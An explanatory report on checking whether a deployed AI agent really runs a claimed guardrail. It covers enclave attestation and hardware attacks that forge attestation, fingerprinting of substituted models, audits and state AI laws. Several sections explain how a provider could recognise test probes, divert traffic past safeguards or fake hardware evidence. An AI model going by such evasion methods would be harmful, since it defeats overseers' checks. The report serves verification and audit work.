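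A safeguard claim reverses these positions, because the customer now suspects the developer, who supplies the software and may also own the machine that produces the evidence. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers the extreme case of an international treaty on AI. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, the technical name for an enclave.) There the suspect is a government, which may have had access to the chips before any inspector arrived and may have influence over the companies that made them. The travel company is less capable than a government, but it still has physical access to its own servers.

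Remote attestation depends on the developer not having access to P, the platform's private signing key. If the travel company had P, it could send customers a valid report containing b7e0…, the measurement of the image with G 3.2, from a server that had never run G. The reproducible build and the transparency log would still be accurate, but they would describe software that the server wasn't running.

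### Renting, owning and designing the chips

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) distinguishes between the party that runs a chip, the party that secures it, and the party that controls the data. The more of these roles a developer takes on, the more easily it can get P.

If the travel company rents servers from an independent cloud, the cloud company runs the chip and the chip maker secures it. To get P, the travel company would need an accomplice at one of them or a serious software flaw. The customer still has to know that the servers really are rented. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a journal app that sends work to AMD and NVIDIA hardware in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The app checks the hardware's evidence before sending anything, but the developers admit that nothing in that evidence shows that a machine is theirs or where it is.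 Users therefore have to take the developers' word that the servers are rented from Azure, even though the protection depends on it. The app also accepts three families of processor although the service uses only one, so a forger could use a key stolen from any of the three. The developers plan to fix both problems.

A developer that buys chips and runs its own servers has physical access to them. For example, Meta runs WhatsApp's Private Processing on AMD and NVIDIA chips, according to *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026). The chip maker still certifies the signing key, but Meta's staff can physically reach the machine. Some attacks don't require opening the machine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's Milan generation of server processors.

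A developer that also designs the chips may not need to extract anything. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a hardware key can, in principle, produce valid reports without having the chip. Apple was in this position when Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Its supply-chain checks, which an outside observer monitors, make it harder for a rogue employee to tamper with a server, but they can't show what Apple does with its own certification keys. Users who distrust Apple may get better evidence for the requests that now go to Google's servers, because independent vendors also sign that evidence.

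### TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM

One earlier estimate put the cost of the equipment an owner would need to attack enclave hardware at about $170,000. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that hobbyists could do it for less than $1,000, using a device built from second-hand parts that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

Attackers obtained remote attestation keys from Intel machines with Intel's highest trust rating, "UpToDate". With those keys they could sign any report for Intel's two kinds of enclave, SGX and TDX. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed at the highest rating.

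The team also ran workloads without protection and still passed NVIDIA's check by presenting genuine evidence from a GPU in a different computer. They didn't need NVIDIA's signing key, because once they had forged the processor's report, nothing reliable connected the GPU's evidence to the machine in use. The applications they defeated included a chat interface for a language model.

Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors. AMD had added a feature to counter earlier attacks of this kind, but it didn't stop someone with physical access. The travel company could use a result like this without forging a report. If the airline accepts bookings signed by G's enclave, the company could approve any payment with a stolen copy of that enclave's key.

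Two related attacks appeared a few weeks earlier. WireTap, from the same two universities, obtained a signing key from an older type of Intel server in under 45 minutes, also for less than $1,000. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used equipment that cost about $50. It defeated both the secrecy of enclave memory and remote attestation, according to Keysight (2025).

If the travel company owns Intel servers and extracts the key from one of them, it can serve every customer from ordinary machines without G. For each connection, it signs a new report containing the customer's nonce, the ordinary machine's public key, the current firmware version and b7e0…. The customer's program accepts all four and sends the booking. The stronger designs that tie a report to its connection don't prevent this, because the company can sign the connection's value too.

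### Outside the chip makers' threat model

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its enclaves. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the affected processors, including the Xeon 6 generation. After WireTap, Intel advised keeping servers in secure buildings and using cloud providers with independent physical security, according to The Hacker News (2025). That advice is sensible for the hospital, but it doesn't help when the developer is the suspect and owns the building, because the developer then controls physical access to the servers.

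In an April technical paper, Intel (2026) described which protections its memory encryption provides. An optional setting called "integrity mode" stores a short check value with each piece of data.

| Protection | Against software attacks | Against physical attacks, standard mode | Against physical attacks, integrity mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Preventing changes to data | Yes | No | Partial |
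| Preventing the return of old data | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" secrecy means the encryption protects data from someone who sees the encrypted version once, such as a thief who steals a memory module, but not from someone who can keep watching it change, such as a developer who owns the server.

The weakness arises because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same result, so patterns in the encrypted data reveal information about the contents. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers avoided this by varying the encryption on every write. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave up this protection on servers to increase the encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. AI workloads need that much memory, so going back to the old design isn't practical.

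Intel has told the TEE.fail team that it can't repair existing processors with an update. In September 2026, *TEE Anchor* still described the fix as a change to the processor's encryption hardware. Bank cards and hardware wallets (small devices that store cryptocurrency keys) have stronger physical protection. But according to *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, chip makers sell enclaves to buyers who won't give up more than a few percent of performance for security.

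The chip makers have been open about these limits. They do not promise to keep the key from a server's owner, so a developer that runs its own servers can't use the chip makers' certificates to prove its own honesty.

### Listed machines and proof of location

Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept reports only from a list of processors known to be in physically secure places. A forged report still identifies the processor whose key was used, so a forger would need a key from a processor on the list. But the list offers little protection if the party being checked writes it, as Meta does for WhatsApp.

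Intel has released tools for a related approach. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identity number in the statement with the one in its remote attestation report. Bronk and colleagues acknowledge that the statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, who need not be the owner. They provide no direct way to withdraw a single statement early, and Intel's tool makes each one valid for five years by default. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity number, which makes its old statements useless.

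Such a statement would be useful to the travel company's customers partly as a warning. If an independent cloud provider has signed it and names itself as the machine's owner, P is probably out of the travel company's reach. If the statement names the travel company as the owner, customers know that the party being checked has the machine.

Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues had asked for something similar in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), before these attacks became public. They argued that remote attestation should tie a protected machine to its cloud provider. The Ritual engineer found that Amazon and Microsoft sign evidence that a machine belongs to their clouds, while Google had no equivalent for its ordinary protected virtual machines. The engineer writes that anyone could start Google's published firmware on a suitable machine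 in a basement and get evidence that looked the same. Google was reportedly working on a fix.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to tie a machine's evidence to a provider's data centre even if the software managing its virtual machines is malicious. A separate project with the same name sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls specific processors. The witnesses don't depend on the provider's signature, but they have to check every processor individually. The project had not deployed its planned technical checks when the Ritual engineer assessed it.

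Proving where a machine is located also doesn't prove who has custody of it. Many companies keep their own servers in rented space in another company's data centre. If the travel company did this, the evidence could correctly place the machine in a guarded building that its engineers are allowed to enter.

### Seals, parallel hardware and revocation

When the developer keeps the machine, a tamper-evident case might reveal that someone has opened it. An independent party would have to seal the case before the developer first had access, because a key extracted before the sealing would still work afterwards. That party would also have to examine the seal later. Seals, cameras and outside observers could miss a short attack between inspections, which is one reason to make some inspections unannounced. None of the three would detect a software-only attack like the one on AMD's Milan processors.

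Some researchers want hardware that doesn't need a guard. The Ritual engineer describes a four-year programme to build a chip that stores no key and instead regenerates it from tiny physical variations in its silicon. Probing the chip tends to destroy those variations. Gloria Z argues for open chip designs that mutually suspicious parties can inspect, and notes that some open security chips are already in commercial products. However, inspecting a design doesn't show that a factory followed it, and neither approach will help with servers that developers are buying now.

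Requiring evidence from several vendors helps if one chip maker is corrupt or has lost its certification key. It does much less against a developer who owns all the machines. TEE.fail affected both Intel and AMD, so a developer who had to forge evidence from two processors might only need to carry out two attacks.

Using several independent operators is more promising. Suppose the travel company runs G on its own server, and a cloud it doesn't control runs a second copy in an enclave. The airline accepts a booking only if both copies have signed it, so a key stolen from the travel company's server isn't enough to make an unapproved payment. The Ritual engineer says that extra operators strengthen guarantees about correct results, since one honest operator can expose a false result, but weaken secrecy, because each operator that holds a secret could leak it. The second copy of G has to see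 the customer's bookings, so the company would give up some privacy for better evidence about payments.

Revoking a stolen key's certificate only helps once somebody has discovered the theft. A chip maker can publish a list of certificates that verifiers should reject, but verifiers have to check it, and jer and extro say their app doesn't yet check AMD's list. A developer that has extracted the key from its own processor has no reason to report it, and its customers see only valid reports. If many customers pooled their reports, they might notice one processor apparently handling more bookings than it could, but a careful developer could avoid detection by extracting keys from several machines.

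### The EFF's doubts about enclaves

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised doubts about enclaves in a September article on messaging apps, *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026). The article starts from end-to-end encryption, which gives users mathematical guarantees that the company running an app can't read their messages. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a user's phone, but they question whether enclaves solve the problem when the work moves to a company's server.

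*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. The results from TEE.fail support this criticism, because Meta has the physical access that the chip makers' security guarantees don't cover.

The strongest argument for enclaves, even when the company controls the hardware, is that they should be compared with the written promise that is all most cloud services offer. At xAI, one person's unauthorised edit changed Grok's instructions, whereas to fake an enclave's evidence a company has to find people willing to attack its own servers, keep using the stolen key and hope that nobody talks. Dionna Glaze, who drove much of Google's work on making its enclave firmware transparent before moving to Apple, makes a version of this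 argument in a statement that the Ritual engineer quotes. In Glaze's view, customers must still trust the host, but enclaves serve to make forced disclosure of their data "technically too expensive", and a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business.

That argument is persuasive for a large company with thousands of employees and a reputation to protect, but much weaker for a start-up whose three founders run all the servers.

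The EFF's objection is also stronger for privacy than for guardrails. A company can copy a message once without the user ever seeing any effect, whereas running its agent without G means cheating repeatedly, and each unapproved payment gives outsiders a chance to notice. The customer's phone can also do some of the work that the EFF wants to keep off servers. It can't run the whole agent, but it can hold the key that approves payments, so the airline doesn't have to rely on the travel company's hardware for that approval.

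### Who can rely on hardware evidence

How much the evidence is worth depends on the developer's arrangement and on whether the verifier can visit the machines.

| Developer | Customer checking remotely | Auditor with physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Rents from an independent cloud, which signs for the machine | Can rely on the evidence if the cloud and the chip maker are trustworthy | Can confirm that the developer has no physical access |
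| Runs its own servers on bought chips | Can use it to catch mistakes, outside intruders and employees who can't reach the hardware, but not a dishonest company | Can rely on it only if independent parties have controlled access to the machines since before delivery |
| Also designs the chips and certifies their keys | Has to trust the developer | Also has to examine how the developer creates and certifies keys |

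Even in the best case, the customer needs the rest of the evidence, including the reference value and a secure way to tie the report to the connection. For an ordinary travel customer, a rented server with this evidence is probably good enough, since breaking into a major cloud's data centre would cost the travel company far more than it could gain from a few unapproved bookings.

Regulators have a harder task because they need to know about every machine, and remote attestation covers only the ones that produce reports. Gloria Z points out that an operator could start a second virtual machine without any monitoring beside one that passes every check. Because the two are isolated from each other, the first machine's report doesn't cover the second. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a data centre has 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations per second, and the operator hides 1% of the capacity.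 At 10^17 operations per second, the hidden part would take about 116 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the research institute MIRI. It could also run agents without guardrails. To find it, a regulator would need other evidence, such as records of electricity use and network traffic.

A government can also undermine a cloud provider's independence. The Ritual engineer warns that US authorities could use national security letters, which are secret demands for records, to make a cloud company or chip maker cooperate. That example is doubtful because the letters cover limited customer records, not signing keys, but governments have other ways to apply pressure. If the state where the cloud provider and chip maker are based backs the developer, a foreign regulator shouldn't treat those companies' signatures as independent evidence.

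## Testing a deployed system from outside

A customer who can't rely on the travel company's hardware can still send requests to the company's agent and study the replies. This takes no special chips or help from the developer. Researchers have become good at identifying which language model produced a reply, but they find it much harder to tell whether a guardrail is running.

### Comparing a service with the genuine model

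Language models choose words partly at random, so two replies from the same model usually differ, and a tester has to compare large samples. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to do this. The tester has a trusted copy of the model and the suspect service continue the same 25 passages, about ten times each. A program then counts the positions at which two completions match, and checks whether completions from one source resemble each other more than they resemble completions from the other.

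Suppose the trusted copy answers "cat" and "car", and the service answers "dog" and "dot". Within each source, the two words match in two positions. Of the four pairs across sources, only "cat" and "dot" match, in one position, so the average is 0.25. The test adds the two averages within sources and subtracts twice the average across them, which gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.25 = 3.5. The tester then shuffles the words into different groups. The other two possible groupings give −2.5 and −1, so the real grouping has the highest value. With hundreds of completions and many shuffles, the tester can estimate how often chance would produce a value as large as the real one.

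In simulations with quantized and watermarked models, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 public services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some were further from them than an entirely different model's would have been. A provider might have quantized the model without saying so or made a mistake in its settings, so the results don't prove that the eleven services cheated. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, but the company had no part in the research.

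*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a provider could easily evade the test. When a simulated provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantized version of the model, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same rate as for an honest provider. Asking a model its name is even less reliable. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) found that one DeepSeek model called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

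### Newer tests for substituted models

Much of the recent work concerns relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined relays that claimed to offer well-known models and found that 45.8% of 24 such services failed an identity check, according to *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Language models are bad at choosing at random, and several newer tests use this to identify them. For example, Tian found that one of Google's Gemma models answered 3 in 94% of cases when asked for a random digit in a new conversation. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) identifies models from the random numbers and strings they produce. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses their choices from short lists, and a full check of 250 requests costs less than five US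 cents.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary requests to test whether a provider is running the model it claims to run. The testers run the claimed model themselves and calculate how improbable each of the provider's replies would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for a shared shift and counts the replies that are still extreme. It works only for models whose weights are public.

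Wang and colleagues' method is the closest to an agent's actual work. They offer a model several equivalent tools, such as three email services, and record which one it picks. A hidden system prompt often changes a model's wording but rarely its choice of tool. When the researchers added such prompts to five genuine models, this test wrongly detected a substitution 7% of the time, compared with 67% and 53% for two older text-based tests.

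| Test | What the tester collects | Substitutions detected | Honest services flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 80 random strings | 85%, when 30% of requests went to another model | 1.7% |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 choices from short lists | Nearly all, when every request went to another model | 5% by design |
| Mei and colleagues | 200 ordinary replies | At least 69% in 13 of 16 cases, when 10% of requests went to another model | At most 6.9% |
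| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 choices of tool | All 630 pairs of models | None of 36, or 7% with hidden system prompts |
| Tian | Four replies late in a conversation | 81% | 5.6% |

These figures come from different models and kinds of cheating, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The 85% figure also excludes about a fifth of the model pairs, which Zhang and colleagues had judged too similar to separate reliably. In one of the three cases below 69%, Mei and colleagues almost never detected the previous release of the same model, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

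A relay can also switch models partway through a conversation. Tian found that the substitute then imitates the style of the earlier replies. When Claude Haiku took over from the more expensive Claude Sonnet, a classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54%. Long conversations also change the output of models that haven't been switched. The random digit Gemma chose most often moved from 3 to 7, so a test based on new conversations flagged the genuine model every time.

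Tian proposes sending the same conversation to the official model four times and ranking the relay's reply against the four answers by how typical it is of that model. An honest relay's reply is equally likely to take any of the five places, so the chance that it comes last in four tests in a row is 1 in 625.

All of these tests need a trusted source of the genuine model. For a relay, that can be the developer's own API. But if the developer is the suspect and keeps the weights secret, the public can compare the service only with its own earlier replies. That comparison can reveal a change, but not that a safeguard was missing from the start. An auditor who tested the model before release could keep its fingerprint and check the public version against it.

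### What a blocked request shows about G

Suppose a tester asks the travel agent to buy a ticket that the customer hasn't approved, and no purchase goes through. G may have blocked the payment, but the tester would see the same result if the model's training made it refuse, the system prompt forbade such purchases, the booking tool lacked permission to pay, or the airline rejected the card. Miao and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their test, which can't distinguish a substituted model from an added tool or some other change in the provider's software.

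A purchase that goes through is more informative, because it refutes the company's claim that G checks every tool call and blocks every unapproved payment. It still doesn't show whether the purchase bypassed G or G checked it and wrongly allowed it.

Because G's source is public, a tester can design more revealing requests. Suppose version 3.1 misreads prices in Icelandic krónur and 3.2 fixes the error. The tester could send two unapproved bookings, identical except that one is priced in euros and the other in krónur. If the agent blocks the first and buys the second, the server is probably running 3.1. If it blocks both, that is weak evidence for 3.2, since some other component might have stopped them.

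### How many probes a tester needs

Assume that 1% of bookings skip G at random, that G blocks every test booking it sees, and that nothing else would stop them. As with an auditor's random sample, the chance that 299 probes all miss the problem is

`0.99^299 = 0.0495`

so 299 probes give a 95% chance of seeing at least one unapproved payment go through.

The task is much harder if G normally blocks only 90% of the test bookings. When 1% of traffic skips it, the overall rate falls to 0.99 × 90%, or 89.1%. A single purchase no longer proves anything, because one probe in ten gets through anyway. The tester has to detect a difference of 0.9 percentage points. For a test that wrongly accuses an honest company 5% of the time and catches a real problem 80% of the time, the required number is

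`n = ((1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.891 × 0.109)) / 0.009)² ≈ 7,050`

With 7,000 probes, the tester would expect 700 purchases if all traffic went through G and 763 if 1% bypassed it. Chance typically moves the total by about 25. This calculation assumes the tester knows that G normally prevents exactly 90% of purchases. If the tester has to estimate that rate from a trusted copy, they need to send about 14,000 probes to the copy and another 14,000 to the deployed system.

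Zhang and colleagues prove how the number of probes needed to detect a substituted model grows as the diverted share of traffic, ε, shrinks, and the same reasoning applies to guardrails. The number grows in proportion to 1/ε if a diverted request can be recognized on its own, and 1/ε² if it can't. When only 0.1% of bookings skip G, the 299 probes in the first case become about 3,000, and the 7,000 in the second become about 690,000.

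A tester with a copy of G can avoid most of this extra work by first running candidate test bookings through the copy and keeping only those it blocks every time. Any purchase would then suggest that the booking had skipped G, so 299 probes would be enough again. This selection makes the test better at finding bookings that skip G, but the results no longer measure how often G catches unapproved payments in general.

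The probes must also reach every route in the same proportions as real traffic. An outsider can include the telephone assistant after learning that it exists, but can't sample a route that nobody has disclosed.

### When the developer recognises testers

The calculations also hold only if the company treats testers like other users. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during emissions tests, and Cai and colleagues describe how an AI provider could do the same by matching incoming requests against known test questions and sending only the matches to the genuine model. If the travel company recognises every probe and runs G on it, every probe will pass, however many the tester sends.

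Tests can be easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple classifier to spot several common types of test question. It recognised 98% of these questions and mistook only 1% of real users' requests for tests. Suppose the company can recognise test bookings equally well and always runs G on the ones it recognises, but skips G on 1% of other bookings. A probe reveals the problem only if it goes unrecognised and skips G, a probability of 0.02 × 0.01, or one in 5,000. The tester therefore needs about 15,000 probes instead of 299.

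Some test questions are harder to recognise. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by asking about facts at the edge of their knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment and rejected none of the 16 honest services. When Tian tried similar questions on the classifier, it recognised none of them as tests at first, and 40% after seeing one example. Tian's own test goes further by using ordinary conversations.

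Tests of guardrails are harder to disguise as ordinary use, because the tester has to attempt something the guardrail should block. Most customers never try to make a payment they haven't approved. The company may also recognise a tester by the account, the payment card or the internet address. A consumer group could recruit ordinary customers who have used the agent for months and ask each of them to make one or two test bookings at unpredictable times.

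Even these customers would mostly try attacks that somebody had already thought of. *PROBE* (2026) trains a small language model to talk to an agent over several turns and find ways to make it break its rules. The method checks the agent's tool calls and stored data as well as its words, so it is designed for the company that runs the agent. It covers only two simulated environments so far, but the approach suits guardrails because it looks for new failures instead of repeating a fixed list of attacks.

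### Rerunning logged requests

A trusted auditor can check replies more directly with the developer's records. The travel company logs each request, the settings and the reply. The auditor picks a random sample, reruns those requests on the declared model and compares the new replies with the logged ones. A customer can do the same with its own records if the model's weights are public. Otherwise, the auditor needs access to the weights.

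The auditor can't expect identical text. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to services running two open models, with random word choice switched off, and the replies never exactly matched those from the same models on the researchers' own computers.

As in training, the cause is usually rounding, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. That order can depend on how many requests the server is handling together as a batch, and therefore on what other customers are doing at that moment. The processor type and software version matter too. In some models, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts of the network process a given word.

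Most of these rounding differences are harmless, but they can change the output when two words are nearly tied. If "confirmed" scores 12.0001 and "booked" scores 12.0000, a rounding difference can change which word the model picks, and everything after that word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same input 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different outputs.

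An auditor can keep one changed word from altering the rest of the reply by feeding the recorded reply through the model instead of generating a new one. At each position, the model then receives the preceding words that the company's server produced. This is also often three to five times faster than generating the reply, because the processor can handle all the positions at once.

TOPLOC, an earlier method, has the provider save a compact record of 128 of the largest values inside the model's final layer. The auditor recalculates them and allows for small differences. Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC misses small changes such as quantization because it uses one threshold for all models. TOPLOC also can't show that the model generated the reply, because a dishonest provider could write any reply, run it through the genuine model and save a valid record.

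Token-DiFR tests a provider's server by checking its choice of words. The provider and the auditor agree on a seed, a number from which both can generate the same sequence of random values. The server adds one of these values to the model's score for each possible word and picks the word with the highest total. Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and the random values are 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest server writes "no". If the log contains "yes", the auditor records a gap of 0.3. Rounding causes occasional small gaps, while a different model or setting causes more and larger ones.

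In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could tell a model quantized to 4 bits from the original. When the tester took one batch from each, the quantized model's batch had the larger average gap more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that compares compressed values from inside the model needed only two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it is weak at establishing who chose the words.

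The method was less sensitive when the honest servers used two types of processor, because the auditor then had to tolerate more variation. For one model, a small change in the randomness setting became hard to detect. A single altered word in a long reply may also barely change the average, so an auditor should examine the largest gaps too. Karvonen and colleagues describe scores that give rare, large gaps more weight.

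Deterministic inference removes numerical differences by using calculation routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. If the auditor has the same model, software and type of processor as the provider, the results should match exactly, and any mismatch needs an explanation. This is practical for a company with uniform servers, but less so for the many providers that use a mixture of hardware and software.

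In *VeriLLM* (2025), a randomly chosen group of checkers reruns part of the calculation, allows for rounding differences and votes on the result. An attacker who controls a modest share of all the checkers could occasionally hold a majority in a small group.

An agent's log must also contain every answer it received from a tool. If the auditor repeats a flight search a week later, the prices will have changed and the agent may reasonably choose another flight. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) describes earlier work by Zhou that instead repeats an agent's run and compares the meaning of its tool use with that of the original run.

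### What a rerun can show about G

Rerunning G is easier than rerunning the agent because G's ordinary code should give the same result every time. Only its classifier's score may vary slightly, which can change the result when the score is near the threshold. If the log records the score, the auditor can see that rounding moved it from 0.7999 to 0.8001, across a threshold of 0.8.

However, a match doesn't prove that G ran before the booking. The company could let bookings through unchecked all day, then run G on the log at night and fill in the verdicts. Attaching evidence to each reply would address this. Publishing a hash of each log entry before the booking takes effect would also address it, with less overhead.

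Random sampling also works poorly here because most bookings are harmless. Suppose 1% of bookings skip G, and one booking in 1,000 contains an unapproved payment. Then only one booking in 100,000 will contain a payment that G should have blocked but never checked. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would have to rerun about 300,000 bookings. If G is a small program, the auditor can rerun the whole log instead. Deliberate probes are more efficient because each one contains an unapproved payment.

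The auditor also needs a complete log. The auditor can look for missing entries by comparing the log with the airline's records or with receipts from the customers who made test bookings.

### Outside tests and hardware evidence

Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method then available could reliably detect substitutions by a determined provider, and that enclaves, which run the model in protected hardware, were the most robust alternative. When they ran a small model this way, its total output fell by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but by 15% with only one. Their conclusion about software methods is partly out of date because newer ones detect much smaller substitutions, but it still holds for a provider that recognises testers. Their conclusion about enclaves also needs qualifying, because a provider with physical access to the hardware may be able to forge the evidence.

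The travel company's customers need both remote attestation and outside tests to check G. Remote attestation can identify the program on a server, which outside tests of a guardrail can rarely do. It can't show whether G stops unapproved payments, but customers can check that with a test booking.

Hardware evidence and outside testing also make each other harder to cheat. If the company forges its hardware evidence and serves everyone without G, a few dozen unannounced test bookings may be enough to expose it, unless another component blocks those bookings. To avoid being caught, the company would have to recognise the testers or leave G out for only a small share of customers. If the hardware evidence is genuine and covers all of the company's public code, a rule that treats testers differently has to appear in that code, where a reader could find it. The company could still hide such a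 rule in a model's weights or on a server that the evidence doesn't cover.

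## Auditors, regulators and penalties for false claims

Customers can learn little from test bookings and hardware evidence about how the travel company is run, but an auditor who can read its settings and question its staff can find out much more.

To check coverage, the auditor can ask the airline for every credential it has issued to the company, then find out which program uses each one. If the airline lists four and G covers only three, the telephone assistant may be using the fourth.

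An auditor can also find out who is able to take G out of service. Remote attestation doesn't show how many engineers can redirect bookings to a server without G, or whether one of them could do it alone. The company's written procedure isn't enough evidence, because people can bypass it, as someone at xAI did with the review process for Grok's prompt. The auditor should therefore ask an engineer to try bypassing the procedure on a test server, and check whether the change goes through and whether an alarm goes off.

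Whether G is adequate is a matter of judgement. If it stops 95% of unapproved payments in the company's own tests, the auditor would still want to know how large the other 5% were, how many customers complained last month, and which attacks the company left out of its tests.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues describe several ways a sound check of one component can mislead. The auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal version. Engineers may change a filter threshold after the audit, or the test copy may never have matched production. Safe components can also form an unsafe system, as when an agent splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. And a company may protect its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief can run the model without guardrails.

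### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and cost | What auditors get | What can still escape them | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | API access to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off, and the company's written statements | Any intentional concealment | Now |
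| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Internal safety documents, sample logs, interviews, and the ability to remove and examine every safeguard | Sophisticated fraud, and problems in anything they didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access to models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Corrupted monitoring tools, collusion or tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
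| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, remote attestation and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | New methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon after January 2026. The last entry under AAL-4 looks less remote since Anthropic and OpenAI announced new cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December.

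At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word that the system they test is the one customers use. At AAL-2, they are supposed to check this, partly with statistical model signatures. These are fingerprints of a model's behaviour, like those researchers use to detect substituted models. Such a signature could show that the travel agent runs the audited model, but it would provide almost no evidence about G.

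To check G, an AAL-2 auditor could ask an engineer to log in to some randomly chosen production servers and compute the hash of the guardrail file. That would catch an unfinished upgrade, but not a company that had programmed its servers to return the expected hash. AAL-2 auditors assume that nobody is actively deceiving them, so this level is suited to finding errors and drift.

AAL-4 is meant to address deception. Besides remote attestation, it includes destroying hardware samples to check for tampering and paying bounties to employees who reveal hidden computing. Brundage and colleagues want this level to be strong enough to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

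No outside audit published since January 2026 appears to have compared a frontier developer's production guardrails with the ones the auditors had examined. The two audits of WhatsApp's Private Processing came close, but both took place before launch, while Meta was still changing the code. In a pilot that Brundage and colleagues cite, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used protected NVIDIA hardware to keep both the model and the tests secret, but only on small systems outside production.

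Many of the report's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, and some of those organisations would gain business if audits became standard. But the contributors also propose safeguards to stop auditors and developers from becoming too close, including cooling-off periods for staff who move between them. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor's fee.

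### What the law lets officials check

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train models with the most computing power. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, no frontier developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

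California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty only for large developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about its safeguards violates SB 53 but can't be fined under that section.

Earlier drafts were tougher. Amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Lawmakers also dropped one draft's requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could later find out exactly what a developer had committed to.

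New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's ban on misleading statements and its good-faith exemption almost word for word, and gives customers no right to sue. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill would have let the state's Attorney General read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. Under the final act, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The act has no audit or inspection clause, but the office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could perhaps use that power to make developers file hashes of the guardrails they are running.

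In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire independent auditors to check their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement doesn't take effect until 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. If a developer promises a particular guardrail in its framework, an auditor would have good reason to check that the guardrail is running.

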